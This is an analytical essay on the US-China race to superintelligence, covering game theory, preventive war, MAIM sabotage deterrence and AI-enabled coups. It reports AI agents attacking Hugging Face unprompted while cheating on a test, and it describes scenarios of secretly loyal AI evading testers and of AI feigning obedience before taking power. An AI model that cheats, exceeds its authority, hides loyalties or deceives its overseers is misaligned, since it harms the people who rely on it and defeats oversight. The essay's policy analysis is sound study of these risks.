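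Fear of losing can also keep a government from holding back, even if winning is worth very little. Katzke and Futerman give a score of 0 to the side that holds back alone, only one point less than it would get in a joint race. For a government that dreads subjection to its rival so much that the score should be −20, holding back is better than racing only if it is at least 72% sure that the rival will hold back too. The game is still a trust dilemma, but two suspicious governments would probably race.

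### What would make it a prisoner's dilemma

A report by Abraham and her colleagues at RAND leaves open what type of game the race to AGI is, such as a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates. The first to develop it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of finishing first. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

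If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* is the value of winning and *B* is the value of coming second. If the gain is more than the shared cost, *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, joint restraint is also stable. For example, if winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. A shared cost of 20 then produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 30 produces something like Katzke and Futerman's game.

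A joint race is stable in both cases because the RAND team assumes that one reckless country creates all the risk, so a second can accelerate without adding to it. The team acknowledges that this assumption may be wrong. If a second racer added enough risk of its own, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

RAND's longer version of the game also suggests that restraint gets harder as AGI approaches. In each round until AGI arrives, countries choose a pace and receive some benefit from ordinary AI. Suppose a country's net gain from accelerating is 10 units. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, an advantage of about 0.5 units per round from keeping to the baseline pace is enough to sustain restraint, but if the chance is 50%, the advantage has to be 10 units per round.

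*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, gives a threshold for the risk of losing control, above which building superintelligence alone is worse than joint restraint. If the benefit of winning is *W* and the harm from losing control is *D*, the threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*). It is 10% if the harm is nine times the benefit, and 1% if the harm is 99 times the benefit. The post is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide here because building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. Ash thought the risk would have to be well over 50% before restraint made sense.

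The post is right that restraint becomes possible at a much lower risk. But at exactly 10%, a state would have to be certain that its rival would also show restraint. At a 20% risk, it would need only 44% confidence, if losing control is still nine times as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes. A deal is conceivable once governments believe AI is somewhat dangerous, but a government has to think it considerably more dangerous before it will act on modest trust.

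Models that produce a prisoner's dilemma tend to leave out the risk of an AI disaster that harms both sides. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always loses by that measure, because it doesn't count shared disasters. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival seems immediate while misalignment seems remote, which may well be how many officials think. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides sabotage each other. He finds that cooperation becomes possible once he adds shared risks such as misuse and misalignment.

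### Accepting a 10% risk

Even a state that takes loss of control seriously may decide to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the US is about to build it and sees a 10% chance of losing control. If the US stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The US considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because stopping is riskier.

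If a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the US increases the risk to humanity by building. That risk is 2% if the US stops (20% × 10%) and 10% if it builds. Building halves the US's own chance of a terrible outcome but makes everyone's chance of losing control five times as high. The US prefers to build only because it treats foreign domination as no better than the end of humanity. If it thought losing control was more than 2.25 times as bad as foreign domination, it would stop. The physicist Arthur Compton gave extinction far more weight than that. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic bomb burning up the atmosphere.

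The 20% also depends partly on what the US does. If Chinese officials see an American project nearing success, they have more reason to start or speed up their own, and the American estimate then rises. Two cautious governments could enter a race this way, each correctly judging that the other had become more likely to build.

### How large the American lead is

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the danger of misalignment was a reason to race. In June 2024 he wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, for example by doing extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. He thought a tight race would be far more dangerous, because neither side could trust an agreement when a lead of a few months might be decisive.

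By most estimates, American AI models lead Chinese ones by about half a year. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

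Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on some coding tests but trailed them in more careful comparisons. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model to be at least four months behind and probably six, and thought its test scores overstated its ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the frontier at hacking, one of the skills that would matter most in a war. These comparisons don't support the claim in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the lead was over, or an American Enterprise Institute fellow's claim that China had caught up, which the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

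Reports that give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage make it look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford's figure of 2.7%, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% in October. These percentages are differences in test scores, and when the best models get nearly everything right, a few points can represent many months of work.

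The lead could grow again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as much as nine months, because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower copy much of the leader's progress cheaply. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven abilities. The same article reports AISI's estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

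Theft could close the gap much faster. A spy who copied a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would get the whole model at once. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could keep its weights safe from a determined state, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Good security also gives rivals more reason to attack, because they can't catch up by stealing the model.

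### Whether a leader would slow down

A six-month lead leaves the US little time for safety work. If Kokotajlo is right that the work would take more than a year, the US could use up its whole lead without finishing. Faster progress makes the lead more valuable, and so harder to give up, but it doesn't give the people who check safety research any more time to think during a pause. Mowshowitz wrote of the gap that "the months are denser now". If progress is twice as fast as it was, a six-month lead covers as much progress as a one-year lead used to.

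Because of distillation, a pause would shrink the American lead somewhat less than this suggests. If Chinese developers depend on learning from American models, they will also slow down when new American models stop appearing. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, and it would be small if Chinese companies could progress as quickly on their own. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American companies at the frontier.

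Those three companies also compete with each other. If the leading one used America's lead over China to slow down, another American company would overtake it long before a Chinese one caught up. None of them could spend six months on safety and stay in front unless the government made all three slow down together. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do this, because it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

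Competition can lead a company to abandon its plan to slow down, as happened at Anthropic. Its original safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Under its new policy, the company promised a delay only if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

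The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited this decision in November when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The company's argument is sound but incomplete. The precipice model supports it, since a team with no lead gains nothing by being careful alone. But the old commitment was meant for exactly this situation, and a promise to pause gives no protection in a race if it ends when competitors press ahead. Dropping the commitment also gave competitors less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic.

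Developers do sometimes give up speed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they slowed down reinforcement learning, though neither stopped releasing new models. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and finds that whether a leading state pauses depends mostly on the size of its lead and on how bad it thinks losing control would be. A state far ahead may rationally pause even while its rival keeps racing, because the leader will probably win anyway. When the two are nearly level, both race unless they regard the catastrophe as far worse than defeat. So Aschenbrenner was right that a large lead makes caution easier, but the US has a small lead and would have to race to enlarge it.

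### Whether China is racing

American officials talk as if there were a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration cites the race as a reason to remove regulation.

The evidence about China is much thinner. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from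 light regulation and know more than the officials they lobby. The RAND team notes evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about having the most advanced models.

The US government hasn't behaved consistently either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on reaching superintelligence first would be very unlikely to let its rival buy chips that help build it. Neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

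There is some evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan in 2025 to pursue it, with more than $53 billion of investment. A state that wanted to win such a race might also keep quiet about it. But the plan is Alibaba's, not the government's, and Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI.

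American companies are clearly racing each other, and the US government wants them to stay ahead of China. It is much less clear whether China is racing towards superintelligence, but it could easily start. Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to if the American narrative of a race takes hold. On Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, racing would be rational for China if it put the chance of American restraint below 1 in 9. A Chinese official who goes by what American leaders say has little reason to put it higher.

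## How the race could lead to a great-power war

A government that expects to lose the race to superintelligence could attack its rival while it still has a chance of winning a war. This would be a preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It could break out before anyone has built superintelligence, and even if nobody ever does.

### The promise a rising power can't make

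War does so much damage to both sides that two governments with similar views of who would win should both prefer a settlement. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it can't bind itself to honor them once it is strong enough to take everything.

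Suppose two states dispute something that will be worth 100 over the next 20 years. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today and would lose 20 in the fighting either way, so war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. Both would do better to split what they are disputing evenly and get 50 each. But in two years one of them will be strong enough to take all of it. Even if that state let the other have everything until then, the other would get only 10 (two years out of twenty), less than the 30 it expects from war, so it does better to attack now.

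A small shift in power need not cause this problem. Suppose the weaker state's chance of winning falls only to 45%. After two years, with 90 of the 100 still to come, war would be worth 0.45 × 90 − 20 = 20.5 to the weaker state, so the stronger state would have to leave it at least that much. Together with the 10 from the first two years, this makes waiting worth up to 30.5, slightly more than fighting. The danger of war therefore depends heavily on how large and sudden a shift governments expect.

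Many people expect superintelligence to bring a very large shift in power. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney finds it hard to imagine any American promise that would still bind the United States once it dominated the world, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work.

### Why war could come before superintelligence

Here is how the commitment problem might play out if the United States were ahead:

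1. Chinese intelligence learns that an American project has almost automated AI research.
2. Analysts in Beijing expect it to reach superintelligence within two years and fear that the result could disarm China.
3. Washington promises to leave China alone, but nobody could make a later president keep the promise.
4. A finished superintelligence might be able to block any attack, so Beijing has to act before then or not at all.
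5. Beijing decides on a limited strike against data centers, betting that Washington won't risk its cities to avenge some computers.
6. Washington can't tell whether the strike will stay limited, and it hits back.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, is misled about how close the project is, or thinks it can win the race. They consider all three unlikely or unattractive. If the rival is unaware, it isn't racing, so there is little reason to race against it. Deceiving it would mean hiding an enormous project's energy use, supply chains and researchers. And a rival that thinks it can win must be so close behind that the leader has no time for safety.

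A rival that can't steal the leader's work has more reason to attack, so better security doesn't remove the risk of war. Moving the whole project to one heavily guarded site also makes it easier to destroy.

The argument depends on the assumption that coming second would be disastrous, which the political scientist Karl Mueller questions in RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, steal what it can, and then put the technology to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control what an American company had built. A Chinese government that thought this way would be more interested in spying on data centers than in bombing them.

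### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole possession of superintelligence, and they think this prospect could stop states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

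Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. But under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so the saboteur doesn't have to survive an attack first. The threatened sabotage would escalate in steps.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | reading developers' messages, getting into their devices |
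| Covert sabotage | stealing model weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | disabling a data center or its power plant, deleting code |
| Physical attack | striking data centers or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | striking many data centers, threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

For this to work, each state must be able to see what the other is doing. It must mainly watch for what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved, and be able to tell such a project from a data center that only runs chatbots. Spies and agreed inspections could together supply this information. AI inspectors might eventually read a rival's code and report whether the rival broke the rules, without revealing any secrets.

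"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends that governments tell each other in advance what they would do at each step, and that they build large data centers far from cities. It recommends leaving those data centers exposed to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. MAIM is meant to last only until states can agree on something better.

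### Whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace

AI progress is hard to see from outside. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might make the opposite mistake and take this for a bid for superintelligence.

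False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to reach superintelligence. Suppose also that a very good intelligence service detects this 90% of the time, and raises a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival is not that close. The chance of a correct alarm each year is then 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so about two in three alarms are false. A government might still attack if it expected that ignoring a real alarm would lead to its subjugation.

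Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. This is a good argument for inspections but a weaker one for threats of sabotage, since a state that fears sabotage also has more reason to hide its AI projects.

Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the long, murky period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, so faster and more open development might be safer. But her proposal depends on openness as much as speed, and racing states have strong reasons to be secretive.

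It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A country can approach full automation of AI research gradually, and no share of the work done by AI, short of all of it, is an obvious reason to start a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that the last stretch might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because progress toward automating AI research is harder to see than a power grid going down.

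Sabotage might also fail. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had earlier argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that MAIM's threat gives a determined state little reason to stop, because a state that stops loses its program just as surely as one whose program is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would still be useful because it would steer the racing state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

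States could make sabotage harder by burying their data centers or spreading training across many sites. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as building normally and cost several hundred billion dollars. They would treat a move underground as a sign of hostile intent. By contrast, RAND's experts recommend such protective measures. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, hide and harden its AI systems while formally promising not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also hope to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

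The two camps disagree mostly because they expect AI to progress in different ways. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side absolute power. If he is right, protected data centers would calm both sides, because neither could gain much by striking first. If progress is explosive, a state that sees its rival building protected data centers may conclude that it has to attack before they are finished.

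Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument for MAIM. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development. By the same estimates, there is a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Not all of those cases would end in war, but that is a large risk to take for a 25% chance of a slowdown.

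### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Much of the fear of superintelligence comes from the idea that it could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation by finding every hidden weapon or stopping every missile.

Fearon gives the most detailed case against this in the RAND collection. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly everything at once, without having practiced on the real target. If there are 100 warheads, submarines and launchers to destroy, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 99% chance overall, it would need a 99.99% chance against each. Better planning could raise these odds, but the attack would still depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as intended, and the defender could add decoys cheaply.

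Fearon thinks missile defense would be even harder, because bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances under its own guidance. States could keep submarines in large inland lakes, or smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. They could protect their weapons from a superhuman hacker by disconnecting them from outside networks and sending orders using random codes on paper. He concludes that even a much richer and better-armed country couldn't safely invade a nuclear one. The United States, for example, can't overthrow North Korea's government by force, even though North Korea has a tiny economy.

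This is a strong argument against a clean victory, but it is less reassuring about peace, because some of Fearon's countermeasures are frightening. If great powers hid nuclear bombs in each other's cities, they might preserve deterrence, but a theft or a mistaken detonation could start the war the bombs were meant to prevent. Fearon admits that the effort to restore deterrence could be dangerous. He also thinks a limited improvement in first-strike weapons could make each side more afraid of the other in a crisis.

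His argument also rests on the limits of physics, information and large organizations, which he thinks would constrain even a superintelligence. He accepts that a machine able to control people's minds would escape most of these limits, but he considers this fanciful. A government less confident in the limits might attack anyway. Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for war than its actual capabilities.

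### Taiwan's chip factories

Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. If China wanted to slow American AI without attacking the United States, it could blockade the island or destroy its chip factories. China would lose less by doing this because American export controls already keep it from freely buying the best chips made there.

Destroying a chip factory would not affect the chips already in American data centers. If a project already had all the chips it needed to reach superintelligence in 2028, a blockade that year would come too late. A Chinese government that wanted to stop the project by cutting off its chip supply would therefore have to act well before it could be sure of the danger.

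Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to make more of its own chips, so that losing Taiwan's would hurt it less. That would eventually remove Taiwan's factories as a target. In the meantime it could create another commitment problem, because Beijing would know that a blockade would hurt the United States less with each new American factory.

A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI. Mueller expects that either side might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Delaney agrees that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. Iran set a partial precedent in March 2026, when it bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

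Fearon worries that better targeting could help China knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. But he guesses that AI would help the defender more over the whole war, because an invading force has to leave cover and cross open ground or water.

### Automated military decisions

Armies have good reason to let AI make decisions, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that governments will give up authority in small, sensible steps until they can't defend themselves without automated systems. Kreps adds that a rare error, such as an AI system inventing a fact, could grow as it passes through a chain of decisions. In a crisis, officials might have only minutes to notice it.

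The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Mueller says there is strong evidence that wars start because leaders decide to fight them, not by accident. But people made the decisions in all those cases, and they usually had time to reconsider. Fearon suggests that hacking might even make generals more cautious, since none could be sure their own systems would work.

Poor control adds a danger that has little to do with speed, which is that a government could mistake an AI's unauthorized attack for sabotage by a rival country. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any order from a person. If they had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, the attack would have looked to Beijing exactly like covert sabotage under MAIM. OpenAI could have explained truthfully that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but Chinese intelligence officers might reasonably not have believed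 it.

### What analysts and war games suggest

RAND's researchers generally consider preventive war over AI unlikely but worth planning for. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash find the danger low in absolute terms, but they think a state would be more likely to go to war to protect a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting there first. The danger may therefore continue after one state wins the race. The winner may have only a brief lead, and it faces the commitment problem in reverse, because its rival can't credibly promise not to catch up.

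Belief in powerful AI seems to raise the risk of war. Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter, concludes from RAND's work that explaining to officials how much AI could change the world may help them prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't yet see China approaching a decisive disadvantage.

There is some historical evidence of restraint. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American leaders had thought a nuclear-armed China might be intolerable, but they came to accept it.

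War games suggest a gloomier outcome. A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that they and other facilitators ran over four years. Players acted as governments and AI companies, chose what to research and how to deal with each other, and saw the consequences over several rounds. Katzke and Futerman report that the lagging sides regularly ended up in direct military conflict. These sides felt entitled to attack because no treaty protected their independence once somebody else deployed transformative AI.

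The games can show how a war might start, but they are weak evidence of how likely one is. The findings come from the facilitators' observations, not from a controlled comparison of different rules. The rules also assume that AI will become transformative, which is one of the main things real governments would be unsure about. And players don't have to live with the consequences of starting a nuclear war, as real leaders would.

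### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A small version of the problem arose this month. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software update can't fix them, and users will have to switch to newer standards built on different mathematics. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to reveal and when.

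On December 2, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, it and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

Foreign governments see that two American companies and the American government knew something important about encryption before anyone else did. A rival can't tell how serious the weaknesses are, how long Washington has known about them, or whether American spies have used them, though there is no public evidence that they have. No satellite could have spotted the discovery, and it crossed none of the lines proposed for MAIM, because the models weren't doing AI research by themselves.

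Other parts of the episode are more encouraging. The warning helps China switch to safer standards too, whereas a government that wanted to exploit the flaws for as long as possible would have kept quiet. The two companies found their weaknesses separately within a few months, so a Chinese developer might soon have done the same. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone's nuclear deterrent is at risk. Fearon's random codes on paper would still be secure, because they don't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

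### What solving the control problem would change

Solving the control problem would make a rival's superintelligence less likely to escape human control but more dependable as a weapon. Whether that makes war less likely depends on what the other side expected to happen without a solution.

Suppose Beijing counts a loss of control over AI as 100 units of harm and American domination as 50. It sees a 30% chance that an American project will lose control and a 70% chance that it will achieve domination, so the expected harm is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65. Beijing would then prefer a war to stop the project if it expected the war to do 60 units of harm. If the Americans solved the control problem, the expected harm from the project would fall to 50, and Beijing would no longer prefer the war.

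Now suppose Beijing expects that, if the control problem stays unsolved, there is a 20% chance that the Americans lose control of their system, a 40% chance that they use it to dominate China, and a 40% chance that their generals won't dare to use it. If losing control counts as a harm of 100 and domination as 50, the expected harm is 20 + 20 = 40. Solving the control problem makes domination certain and raises the expected harm to 50, so a breakthrough could provoke an attack that Beijing had been willing to forgo. If Beijing thinks domination is as bad as losing control, solving the problem can't reduce its fear.

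A solution to the control problem could also make sabotage a weaker deterrent. Delaney suggests that China might plant a hidden fault in an American model, or claim to have done so, to stop the US military from relying on it. Researchers could disprove a false claim if they could prove that the model was sound.

But control could also help with Fearon's original problem. A president can't bind a successor, but Delaney suggests that the United States might build its AI so that it can't help overthrow foreign governments or let anyone build a replacement without the same restriction. Such a promise would mean little if the AI might ignore its instructions. Reliable control would let the United States make a kind of commitment that no great power has ever been able to make. Beijing would still need a way to check that the restriction was there and that the Americans couldn't remove it.

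## How controlled AI could serve a dictatorship

If the United States could build AI that never broke a promise to Beijing, it could also build AI that always obeyed a president. Even dictators have had to plan for the possibility that soldiers, officials and workers will disobey, as they sometimes do. A ruler with enough obedient AI to do their work would no longer need their cooperation.

### Why rulers need other people

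Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the people a ruler depends on. Soldiers and police supply force, civil servants carry out orders, and workers produce the wealth that pays for both. Any of these groups can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Communist hardliners in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but elite units refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

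In an established democracy, someone plotting a coup has trouble finding accomplices, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each has an independent 90% chance of joining and keeping quiet. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI does the work of 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a plotter could gain a lot by replacing only some of the officers with AI.

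A coup may not require many troops. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army did not intervene.

Ordinary citizens could also lose influence. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable than governments funded by taxes, because they depend less on their people's work. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might be in the same position. A general strike would also do little harm to an economy run by machines.

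### Three ways to do without them

A leader could openly make an AI workforce loyal to himself. Presidents are usually commanders-in-chief, so a president could plausibly insist that military robots follow his orders. Under pressure to deploy quickly, developers might train the robots to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first when they conflict. In civilian offices, he could use AI to replace officials who delay his orders or talk to journalists. He could also use cheap AI labor to enforce every minor regulation against his opponents and hardly any against his friends.

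Someone could also give AI systems a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI project is best placed to do this. Doing so today would take a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Once AI does the research, few people may be watching, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next.

Exclusive access to the best AI is dangerous even if no army or ministry has automated anything. A small group could use it to plan a political campaign, hack into military systems or design weapons, while everyone else relied on much weaker models. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a few months' lead matters more as progress speeds up. The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026 gave two companies and one government a mild version of this advantage.

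A usurper could attempt a coup with AI that only pretended to be obedient. Forethought thinks the coup might succeed at first, until the AI took power for itself. Solving the control problem would therefore matter most to a dictator who wanted to stay in charge.

### From a research project to a coup

One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three routes:

1. In 2030, the US government merges frontier AI development into a single effort, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority.
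2. Once AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
3. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.
4. His AI workforce does so, and each generation passes the loyalty on. Outside testers find nothing, because the project is far ahead of them.
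5. The military deploys drones, tanks and communications networks that run on these systems.
6. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, combat robots surround the White House. The generals can't override them, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

Reeves doesn't set out to become a dictator. Each step seems justified to him, which makes the story more believable than one about a lifelong conspirator. The decisive step is probably the second, when the last people who could have objected lose their jobs.

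The scenario also depends on several things going right for Reeves. A single project must have an enormous lead, and the army must buy nearly everything from it. Reeves must also solve much of the control problem himself, because his AI systems have to pass on their loyalty through several generations without acquiring goals of their own. With alignment methods like those of 2026, he would be taking a huge risk.

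### Doubts about replacing so many people

A state relies on people in thousands of different jobs, many of them physical, such as guarding prisoners, repairing drones and running power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will be adopted slowly applies especially to armies. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power also apply here, since a coup that depends on thousands of machines working together could fail for ordinary reasons.

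Forethought expects competition between militaries to gradually overcome their caution about automation, though it accepts that full automation will take time. It cites an estimate that humanoid robots, which now cost about $18 an hour to run, could eventually cost less than $1 an hour. It also argues that a usurper could use human supporters to take power and replace them afterwards.

The doubters' case is stronger when it comes to running a country than seizing one. A few well-placed units and a paralyzed opposition might be enough for a coup, but a ruler who then wanted to govern without anyone's cooperation would have to automate most of the state. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of automation, that would take decades, during which the ruler's human helpers could still turn on him. If there is an intelligence explosion, he might need their support for only a few years.

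### How such rule could last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. It does not claim that anyone is likely to do this. It reviews why governments have fallen in the past, including the three causes Caplan stressed (succession, loss of belief and outside rivals).

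| What has brought governments down | How a regime with AGI could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Foreign powers | by dominating all of them, or by joining them in a world government |
| Leaders aging and dying | by leaving power to AI systems, which don't age |
| New technologies and ideas | by stopping research and debate that might change people's values |
| Revolt by soldiers and police | by giving their jobs to loyal AI systems |
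| Revolt by everyone else | by watching them closely and having overwhelming force |

Founders of regimes have always had to rely on successors who could reinterpret their wishes after they died. A regime with AGI could instead store those wishes in an AI system that had questioned the founder at length and could rule on situations the founder never imagined. It could keep many copies of the system in different places and follow the majority when they disagreed. If each of eleven copies had an independent 1% chance of being corrupted, the chance that most of them would be corrupted is about one in two billion.

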